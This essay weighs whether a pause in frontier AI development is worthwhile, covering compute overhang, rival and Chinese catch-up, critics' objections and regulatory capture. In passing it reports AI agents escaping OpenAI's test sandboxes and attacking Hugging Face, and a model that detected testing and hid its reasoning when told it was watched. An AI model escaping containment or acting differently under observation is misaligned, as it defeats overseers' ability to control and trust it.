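The agents were quick because each experiment was quick. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when agents have been working for days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about a week. If researchers need a week to see whether a fix has worked, they can run 52 trials one after another in a year, about a third of what these agents managed in two days. Running trials in parallel would take a great deal of computing power. Some faults have no test at all, so an automated researcher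 has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The study supports Amodei on one point, because the work needed an agent far more capable than GPT-4, which makes 2026 a better time than 2023 to gain a year. It also supports Lifland, because the fast progress it shows was on faults that people already know how to measure, and those are probably not the ones that would take many years to fix.

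### When a month of delay buys much, and when it buys little

A month's pause helps much only if it delays dangerous AI by close to a month. Lifland gives very uncertain estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. If a company waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, full automation of AI research would come about two months later. If it delayed one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, while its other research continued, dangerous capabilities would come only two or three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this second delay, but stopping one stage of training while the rest continues still seems to delay dangerous AI very little.

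People and computing power also have to move to safety work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues wanted any slowdown to push companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Even then, they were not certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the downsides. If researchers spend the pause preparing a bigger training run, they mostly gain a head start on that run.

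Extra time can make AI safer only if the models are good enough to learn from and researchers can trust what they see. Researchers can learn more from more capable models but may be less able to trust what they observe. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A month spent studying a model that behaves well only under observation could make researchers more confident without making AI safer.

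Timing matters most to people who expect dangerous AI soon. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thought that superintelligence might arrive in early 2028 if nobody slowed down. He argued that in many of the cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment along the way, only a pause or aggressive pacing within the next six to twelve months would avoid catastrophe. If he is right, an extra month in 2027 is worth far more than one in 2023 was. But if dangerous systems are decades away, researchers can do the same work without a pause.

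If alignment takes many years, as the AI Futures Project believes, a one-month pause would allow only a little of the research needed. The group still wants a pause as soon as possible, because it would show China that the United States is serious and give the two governments time to negotiate a longer slowdown. On that view, the month's value depends mostly on whether they reach an agreement.

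## Would a pause backfire?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would leave the world in more danger than if nobody had stopped. They give two main reasons. First, computing power would build up while training was paused, so AI would advance in one jump when the pause ended. Second, developers who ignored the pause would catch up with those who observed it.

These objections mostly apply to different pauses, so raising both at full strength against the same pause overstates the danger. If every developer stops, nobody catches up, but chips accumulate everywhere. If only some stop, they lose ground, but the others keep building the intermediate models, so the world faces no sudden jump.

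### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and developers can use all at once when it ends. Scott Alexander explained the worry in *Pause For Thought*. AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because chips get faster and cheaper. He thought a pause might slow progress on algorithms very slightly, since researchers would have fewer large models to try their ideas on, but would not slow progress on hardware at all.

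Suppose the compute available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year, and factories keep making chips during the pause. After *t* years, the available compute would be 5ᵗ times its level when the pause began. After six months, it would be √5, or about 2.2, times that level.

| Months since the pause began | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
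| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms also improve threefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, and the first run after a six-month pause is worth √15, or about 3.9, times the old maximum. After a two-year pause, the growth in compute alone makes it 5², or 25, times the old maximum.

From the sixth month on, the two columns are the same. Chips accumulate during the pause, but unused computing time can't be saved for later, so the pause doesn't push anyone above the old trend. The harm that critics claim must therefore come from the intermediate steps it skips. Alexander wants those steps because gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before they encounter more powerful ones.

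### Checking the growth rates

The fivefold rate is up to date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) a rate of 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. Across that interval, the jump would be 2.0 to 2.4 times after six months and 16 to 36 times after two years.

But this is the growth of training runs that developers actually carried out, and some of it came from training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Developers can't save up training time during a pause, and one that starts a longer run afterward has to wait longer for the result. Without the increase in run length, growth is about 3.6 times a year and the jump after six months is 1.9 times. Runs may stop getting longer anyway, since there are economic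 reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and developers are on course to reach that limit around 2027.

The supply of chips grows even more slowly, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increasing about 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories have outpaced this by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects total production may constrain them within a few years. If a developer's compute grew only as fast as the chip supply, the jump would be 1.6-fold after six months and a little over 6-fold after two years, far below 25-fold.

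The threefold rate for algorithms is the weakest number in the example. It is an assumption, and a pause might lower it by preventing the large experiments that show whether a new method works.

### How big is the jump?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 24 times as much, although it labels that figure speculative. A two-year pause followed by a 25-fold jump in training compute would therefore be like going straight from GPT-4 to a model on the scale of Grok 4. Testers would have had no chance to learn from the faults of models released in between, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3.

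The jump after a six-month pause would be much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have recently gained 14 points a year, or about 7 points in six months. That is slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points. OpenAI released several models between those two. Had it skipped them, testers would have had less practice, but it is hard to see how that would have been catastrophic.

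Compute is also a poorer guide to capability than it was in 2023. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Grok 4 scores 147, yet Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about an eighth of Grok 4's. If a pause covered only large pretraining runs, post-training would still produce some of the intermediate gains in capability. That would leave less overhang when the pause ended, but it would also defeat much of the purpose of pausing. In 2023, Nora Belrose predicted that laboratories operating legally would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by training models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

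### Making the jump smaller

One reply to the overhang objection is that a pause would discourage people from buying chips. This effect would be larger in a longer pause. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys about 49% more AI chip performance each year. If buyers stopped increasing their spending on the day the pause began, the world's stock of chips would grow to 1.5 times its initial size in six months, compared with 1.6 times if spending had kept rising. Over two years, it would grow to 3.8 times its initial size instead of 6.25. These figures assume that the stock had been growing in step with sales before the pause and that no chips wear out.

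The reply that a pause would lead buyers to order less computing capacity is almost worthless for a six-month pause and fairly good for a long one. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity due to open during a short pause is already under construction. Buyers also might not cut back at all, because companies could still sell access to their existing models during a pause on training, and the top laboratories use less than half of the world's AI compute.

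Another reply is that governments could lift the limit gradually, for example by letting the largest permitted run double every three months after the pause ends. The cap would rise 16-fold a year while the available compute rose fivefold. After a six-month pause, developers would return to the old trend in about eight months, having passed through the intermediate sizes. After a two-year pause, catching up would take nearly three years.

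That is a long time to maintain a limit that every leading developer has the chips to break. Belrose thought that as countries outside the pause began to catch up, political pressure would mount to end it quickly, making a gradual exit much harder. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the whole overhang at once, or need ever harsher international pressure to keep it going.

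The overhang objection is therefore fairly weak against the six-month pause the 2023 letter asked for. It is a serious problem for a pause of several years, unless whoever imposes the pause can also control how it ends.

### How far behind are the others?

The catch-up objection applies to any pause that some developers do not join. Alexander pointed out that a badly enforced pause handicaps the companies most concerned about safety, because they are the most likely to comply. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, or to work for them remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories to train models on hardware abroad, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily while they had the chance.

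How much this matters depends partly on the size of the lead. A developer can stop for six months and still be first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is two months ahead.

**Rival companies.** *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scores in Epoch AI's index are consistent with that estimate. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. At 14 points a year, the four-point gap between OpenAI and Meta is about three and a half months. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so even the order is uncertain.

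These scores are for models that outsiders could test, and a company may have a better one in private. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's slowdown, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. If so, Anthropic has already given up part of its lead out of caution, although it held back a finished model and did not stop training.

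**China.** Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate uses scores up to December 2025. Analysts measure the lag by comparing the dates on which each country reached a given level, but a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that matching it to the next American model above or below overstates or understates the lag, and prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress and compare the lines.

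A small difference in scores can amount to a lag of months. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which it described as near parity. But on Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro. At the recent rate of progress, a gap of that size takes more than six months to close.

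The seven months also reflect whatever Chinese companies gain by following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation, wait until the best training data gets cheaper, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of it. ChinaTalk concludes that without American work to follow, China would be 13 or 14 months behind.

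If this is right, an American halt would slow China down as well, because Chinese companies would soon run out of new models to learn from. They might draw level after seven months if they kept up their present speed, or after something closer to 14 if they had to do the work themselves. This is only a rough inference from ChinaTalk's figures, since the article itself considers milder measures than a halt. One is a limit on American companies' compute. Suppose they gave up half of it, so that their advantage fell from 16-fold to 8-fold, and suppose the lead depends on the logarithm of that advantage. Then

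13 months × log 8 ÷ log 16 = 9.75 months

Halving compute would reduce the lead over Chinese companies by only a quarter. The other measure is to delay releases, which ChinaTalk thinks would roughly preserve the gap, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to copy.

The weak point in this argument is the estimate of how much distillation helps, which ChinaTalk says rests on scarce evidence. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence shows its safeguards have cut the data that copiers can harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, China should fall further behind whether or not anyone pauses, but it would also lose less if American companies paused.

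**Openly released models.** Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and train them further. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best of these with the best closed models on Epoch AI's index. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. But the average gap was 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. The choice of method can evidently change the estimate by several months.

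Open models raise a different problem than rival companies do, because nobody can recall them once they are released. A frontier developer might pause to give people time to prepare for a dangerous capability, such as hacking. If the makers of open models keep going, they may give everyone that capability about four months later. Even if they join the pause, the models already released will remain available. Several of the strongest open models, including Kimi K2.6, are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies would not cover their developers.

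### What rivals did during the slowdowns of 2026

The catch-up objection got a small test in late 2026, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January and Google carried on. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a new Google model on 18 November. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* noted that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gave its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined set of tests, as 61. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57.

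The dates do not support the view that this was a rival taking advantage of Anthropic's restraint. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, twelve days after Neon came out. Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay on 26 October, but that left Google only about three weeks to respond, and most of the Gemini 4 family must have been well under way by then. Anthropic was also still releasing models, and brought out Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

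A release reflects training from months earlier, so if the delay sets Anthropic back, that will probably show in the models released in 2027. Even then, nobody will know how good its next model would have been without the delay. The case shows that one company's slowdown doesn't necessarily stop another from releasing models, but it can't show that Google sped up because of the delay or that it hurt Anthropic.

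Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yet its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors approved, since Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that same day.

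Within hours of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed down in August, when it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A PYMNTS headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, described Meta as speeding up. The 2026 slowdowns do not settle whether rivals respond to restraint by racing, but at least one rival responded by proposing limits.

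A delay of a few weeks may also put a developer further behind than it used to. WPXI reports an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is true of its rivals too, a month's lead now amounts to about twice as much progress as it did then.

### Would China follow?

President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The article suggests that scientific rivals may be able to hold back but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

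Amodei partly agrees with the president. One reason he calls a pause undesirable is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he does not think this rules out going more slowly. As Zvi summarises his answer, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The main one is restricting chip exports. Alexander thought in 2023 that this would slow China only a little, because its own chips would eventually be good enough. But if a slowdown lasted only a year or two, it might end before those chips were good enough.

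The AI Futures Project sees competition with China as a reason to pause now and open negotiations. Lifland adds that if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race regardless, the United States should resume development, as slowly as it can without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. A failed attempt would then use up only part of the US lead. Three months of talks would reduce an average seven-month lead to four months, or to one month if they began when the gap was at its narrowest. Because the lead would shrink as talks continued, China would have a reason to prolong them.

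Whether an American pause could persuade China to stop too depends on what China's leaders want. It would remove their main reason to continue if they would rather both countries stopped than win a race to a technology they might not control, but it would give them a chance to get ahead if they would rather win. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe thought nuclear weapons showed that such pauses were impossible, since many countries built them. David Manheim replied that arms treaties had limited their spread, and that countries had also banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Those bans are encouraging, but neither cloning nor those chemicals offered anyone the kind of advantage that governments now expect from AI.

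In his second essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't commit either side to slowing down, but it gives the two governments a starting point.

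## What did critics say a pause would cost or miss?

Some critics of the 2023 letter would have objected even if every developer had joined the pause and no chips had piled up. They thought the letter focused on the wrong harms, or that people would lose too much by waiting. Others feared the power that a long pause would give to governments and big companies, or could not tell what the pause would cover.

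### Harms already happening

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March 2023 in a statement on the site of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" while companies were already exploiting workers, taking massive amounts of data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They blamed this focus on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's moral decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology.

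The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as artists, gig workers and the workers who filter disturbing material out of chatbots.

The critics went too far when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the present harms. It asked for liability when AI causes harm and for ways to tell real media from synthetic, and they praised the second request. But it did not address exploited workers or stolen data. The critics' demand for disclosure would have helped rival laboratories work out where the pause began.

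Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. For each danger in the letter, they described a more ordinary one that was already hurting people. The letter warned of a flood of propaganda, but they thought spreading disinformation was much harder than writing it, and worried more about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The letter also warned that machines could take every job, while Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. They responded to the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation by describing security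 flaws, such as assistants that an attacker could trick into leaking data or shutting down systems.

Both groups said the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and much of that criticism is now out of date. DAIR treated "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary, but by 2026 AI agents had beaten human safety researchers at fixing seven known faults in small models, though the contest favoured the agents. The warning against seeing a sentient being behind the text still holds, because neither that contest nor the attack on Hugging Face is evidence of sentience. The rule that responsibility lies with the builders also holds, because OpenAI chose the test and built the sandboxes its agents escaped from.

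Narayanan and Kapoor were more accurate about where trouble would come from. They expected new risks to arise mostly from connecting models to other software, and the agents in July 2026 did their damage through such connections. But they had treated security as a real risk and loss of control as science fiction, and the attack was both a security breach and a loss of control. They also wrote that existing models posed the security risks they had in mind, without any leap in capability. That was true of a person tricking a chatbot, but the models of 2023 were too weak to run a hack for days as hundreds of agents.

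A pause on new models does nothing for people whom existing models have already harmed. This is the critics' best point, and it doesn't depend on any forecast. Supporters can reply that governments could both pause new models and address existing harms, and that the rules listed in the letter covered some of those harms. It is harder to say whether the talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, and neither text offers much evidence beyond its authors' impression of the debate.

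### The benefits of not waiting

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng argued against a pause in *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*, an online discussion on 7 April 2023. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng thought AI was already creating tremendous value in areas such as education and health care, and that a model better than GPT-4 would help all of them. LeCun compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he blamed for turning a leading centre of mathematics and science into an intellectual backwater.

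LeCun and Ng also thought it was too early to worry. LeCun asked how anyone could design seat belts before the car existed. Ng guessed that AI rivalling humans at everything might be 30 to 50 years off, and couldn't see what a six-month pause so early would achieve. He approved of the limits scientists put on recombinant DNA research in 1975 because governments can't switch off an escaped pathogen, whereas they can order a company to shut down its servers.

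Ng said he saw no realistic risk of AI escape, and thought it would be implausible for decades at least. He meant escape by a system clever enough to outwit billions of people, which has not happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI can escape its enclosure long before it is that clever. But people did stop them, which supports his point about servers, though that point is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download.

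LeCun proposed regulating products and leaving research alone. A regulator would halt a product once a small trial had shown real harm, much as car makers added brakes and seat belts over time. But he also said that OpenAI was now doing product development, not research, so his distinction does little to protect the training runs that the letter wanted to stop. A rule that applies only once a product reaches the public also would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was testing what The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes as an unreleased research model.

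The proposed pause would have done less harm than Ng suggested. Schools and hospitals could have kept using GPT-4, and developers could have kept improving it. People would have lost six months' use of a better model.

### When is a delay worth it?

A simple calculation shows how much safety a delay has to buy. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that AI will bring the same amount of benefit every year, and that a catastrophe would destroy 100 years' worth. A six-month delay costs half a year of benefits. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, it saves 1% of 100 years, which is one year, so it is worth having. It breaks even at half a point:

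reduction in risk needed = length of delay ÷ years of benefit at stake = 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.5 percentage points

If the delay itself creates some risk, for example by letting a careless rival get ahead, its benefits have to offset that risk as well.

| Years of benefit at stake | Reduction needed if the delay adds no risk | Reduction needed if the delay adds 1 point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
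| 100 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 1.05 points |
| 1 billion | Almost nothing | Just over 1 point |

The stakes depend on how much a person values future benefits. If they value each year's benefits 1% less than the previous year's, at most 100 years' worth of benefits are at stake, however long AI lasts. At 5% a year, the limit is 20 years' worth.

The benefits lost by waiting matter a good deal to people who care mostly about the next few decades. Those losses are nearly negligible to people who count a very long future, and their main question is whether the pause would backfire.

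Longer delays have to remove much more risk to be worthwhile. If 100 years are at stake, a two-year slowdown has to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, and a thirty-year stop has to reduce it by 30. Scott Alexander put the risk at about 20%, so on these assumptions even a thirty-year stop that eliminated it would not be worthwhile unless he placed a higher value on the future.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in his essay *Astronomical Waste* that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Since 10 million years is one percent of a billion, this implies that at least a billion years are at stake. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) lists the assumptions behind this conclusion: settling two galaxies is twice as good as settling one, replacing everyone alive with other people is no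 loss, the distant future counts as much as the present, and the delay does not change what kind of civilisation eventually results.

Matthew Barnett found none of the four overwhelmingly convincing. He thought that giving more weight to people now alive makes delay look risky in its own right, since AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. He cited work by Chad Jones suggesting that a surprisingly high risk of extinction may be acceptable in exchange for getting AI sooner.

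The formula gives the reduction in risk that would justify a pause, but nobody can measure whether a pause would achieve it. Half a point is a small reduction, and a few months of good rule-making might have achieved it in 2023. But it is far too small to detect in anyone's estimates, and one point of added risk would triple the reduction needed. In his second essay, Amodei argues that the chance of an AI disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build AI. The value of a delay also depends on how people build it.

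### Enforcing a long pause

Barnett was unsure about a short pause and mainly argued against an indefinite one. He saw a 10% to 50% chance of something like it, meaning legal limits with no set expiry date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban the technology outright, or extend a temporary ban, as Germany did in 2011 when a three-month halt to nuclear power became part of a plan to abandon it. They might also make the rules too strict for anyone to meet. Building a nuclear plant is legal in the United States, yet the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Alexander similarly writes in *Pause For Thought* that regulation usually prevents bad things but prevents good things as well.

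Barnett argued that a long pause would need steadily more policing because training keeps getting cheaper. He used an estimate that human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an amount of compute that cost about $1 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 20 times as much compute, so a compute cap at GPT-4's level would one day fail to stop human-level AI.

Falling computing prices could undo a government effort to make chips scarce. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if a worldwide ban made chips 11 times as expensive, three and a half halvings would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Barnett cites an estimate for image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months. At that rate, better algorithms and cheaper hardware would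 together offset the elevenfold increase in about two years.

Researchers find better algorithms in small experiments and share them in papers. To stop that, Barnett argued, governments everywhere would have to watch individual researchers and suppress what most people regard as free speech. Any country that allowed the research could become enormously rich. He compared this to tax havens, which governments have failed to abolish even though the rewards for running one are much smaller. He thought a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a "global police state", and that the habits it created might outlast the pause. He didn't accuse campaigners of wanting a police state, and he agreed that one would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe.

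Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant in the debate, replied in the comments that people and governments would almost certainly drop the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, the likely outcome is a failed pause, which is much less frightening than totalitarianism. Barnett answered that the risk of totalitarian government was not far-fetched, since about a quarter of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies.

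David Manheim thought Barnett was attacking a proposal that hardly anyone in the debate had made. His own plan already permitted safe systems, and it was meant to put a way of stopping in place before anyone knew whether they would need it. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed the letter, that many others had called for an indefinite pause, and that he was entitled to take them at their word.

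His argument is strong against a ban of several decades but weak against a pause of a year or two, because over a short period the most capable models will still need tens of thousands of chips, and governments can leave individual researchers alone. One of his premises is also weaker now. He wrote that the case for catastrophe was abstract and had little to do with how real AI systems behaved, and he cited GPT-4's good behavior as evidence against it. The events of July 2026 gave people who make that case a real example, though one much smaller than the disaster he was discussing.

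### Who gains from the rules?

Other critics worry more about companies than governments. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the concentration of power through proprietary AI is a bigger danger than everything else, and he blamed it on people who want to restrict access to AI for safety reasons.

Spinellis (2023) complained in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that the letter, by setting its limit at GPT-4, would mainly have stopped OpenAI and given everyone else time to catch up, including companies whose staff had signed it. This makes the letter an odd target for the opposite charge, that a pause helps the leader.

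The charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it, fits better when the leading companies propose the rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring such accusations, and his September essay brought many.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that the two companies were the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission. He saw no reason to suspend antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on how fast to move, or to let government approval replace liability for harmful products. If they insisted on regulation first, he would see it as an attempt at regulatory capture.

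Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how the rules could favour large firms. An audit costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. If it cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Liability grows with the harm a product does, so it falls more heavily on big companies. Townhall and The American Conservative also doubt that METR, which Amodei named as a suitable outside evaluator, is independent of Anthropic.

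Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf did not want it to decide how fast everyone should go. His objection holds even if Amodei is sincere. Anthropic's commercial stake is also a political problem, since Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

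Amodei replied in a post on X that treating all regulation as capture is too simple, and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Such an exemption answers most of the argument about audits, because a start-up would have to pay for an audit only once it could afford a frontier training run, which costs far more. It does less for the makers of open models, who may reach the threshold and then be unable to maintain the safeguards the law requires once anyone can download the weights.

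The economist Alex Tabarrok offered another defence. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he argued that real capture takes years and happens mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. The same article also gives a reason for doubt. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it. One point in question was whether federal rules would override state laws.

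By the end of November, Amodei had made concessions on two of the critics' complaints. He now wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he said that complying with them should not excuse a company from liability. Anthropic had also delayed a training run without waiting for permission, roughly as Sacks had told it to do, though Amodei kept asking for a law. This doesn't prove that his motives are pure, but a rule can be good for both Anthropic and the public, so the details of the bill matter more than who proposed it.

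### Where exactly to stop

Sam Altman said at an MIT event on 13 April 2023 that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of the letter, and said that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release, partly to study its safety. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5.

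Altman had an obvious interest in finding fault with a letter aimed at his company. But Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the DAIR statement and had no wish to help OpenAI, also complained that the threshold was unclear (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Altman also criticized the letter for leaving out the safety problems of other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 (The Decoder, *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2023). The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which gave the model access to the internet and other software. A limit on training would not have applied to them. Around the same time, Altman predicted that the era of giant models would end and that improvements would come "in other ways" (Meyer, 2023). He was early, because training runs kept growing, but the later shift to post-training partly supported his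 prediction.

The Future of Life Institute had answered such complaints by suggesting a limit on training compute. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, suggested that the most important thing is to pause when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. That threshold describes what people fear better than a compute limit does, but, like any limit based on capability, it is hard to apply before the model exists.

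Altman did not propose a better line in 2023. A month later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Fortune (2023) observed was hardly more nuanced. When he and Greg Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in November 2026, OpenAI suggested tracking a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next piece of text. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News, so companies' scores are hard to compare.

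## Is it better to slow down, or to stop only at set limits?

A six-month pause ends on a set date, even if nothing has become safer. The main alternatives either make the stop depend on a danger sign and a safety test, or let developers continue more slowly. The AI Futures Project still wants a pause, but with negotiations instead of a set end date.

| Proposal | What starts it | What ends it | Who decides | What carries on |
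|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause in a company's policy | A model becomes too dangerous for the company's safeguards | Better safeguards | The company | Work on less dangerous models |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | A company finishes a much stronger model | 60 to 90 days pass, or more if an agency says so | Congress and the agency | Research with older models; safety work with the new one |
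| Capability thresholds (Amodei) | A model reaches a set level without matching safety | Safety catches up | A government agency | Work below the threshold |
| Capability ceiling (OpenAI) | Models reach an agreed score | Proof that people can monitor them; a higher limit then applies | Developers jointly, and eventually "society" | Work below the ceiling |
| Immediate pause (AI Futures Project) | It starts as soon as possible | A slowdown agreed with China, or failed talks | Governments | Use of existing models |

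### Promises to stop

The 2023 letter quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. This is the basic idea of a conditional pause, which people can support without first agreeing on how soon dangerous models will arrive. Someone who thinks they are decades away can promise to stop when one appears and expect not to have to stop for a long time, while someone who expects them in two years gets a pause when it is needed.

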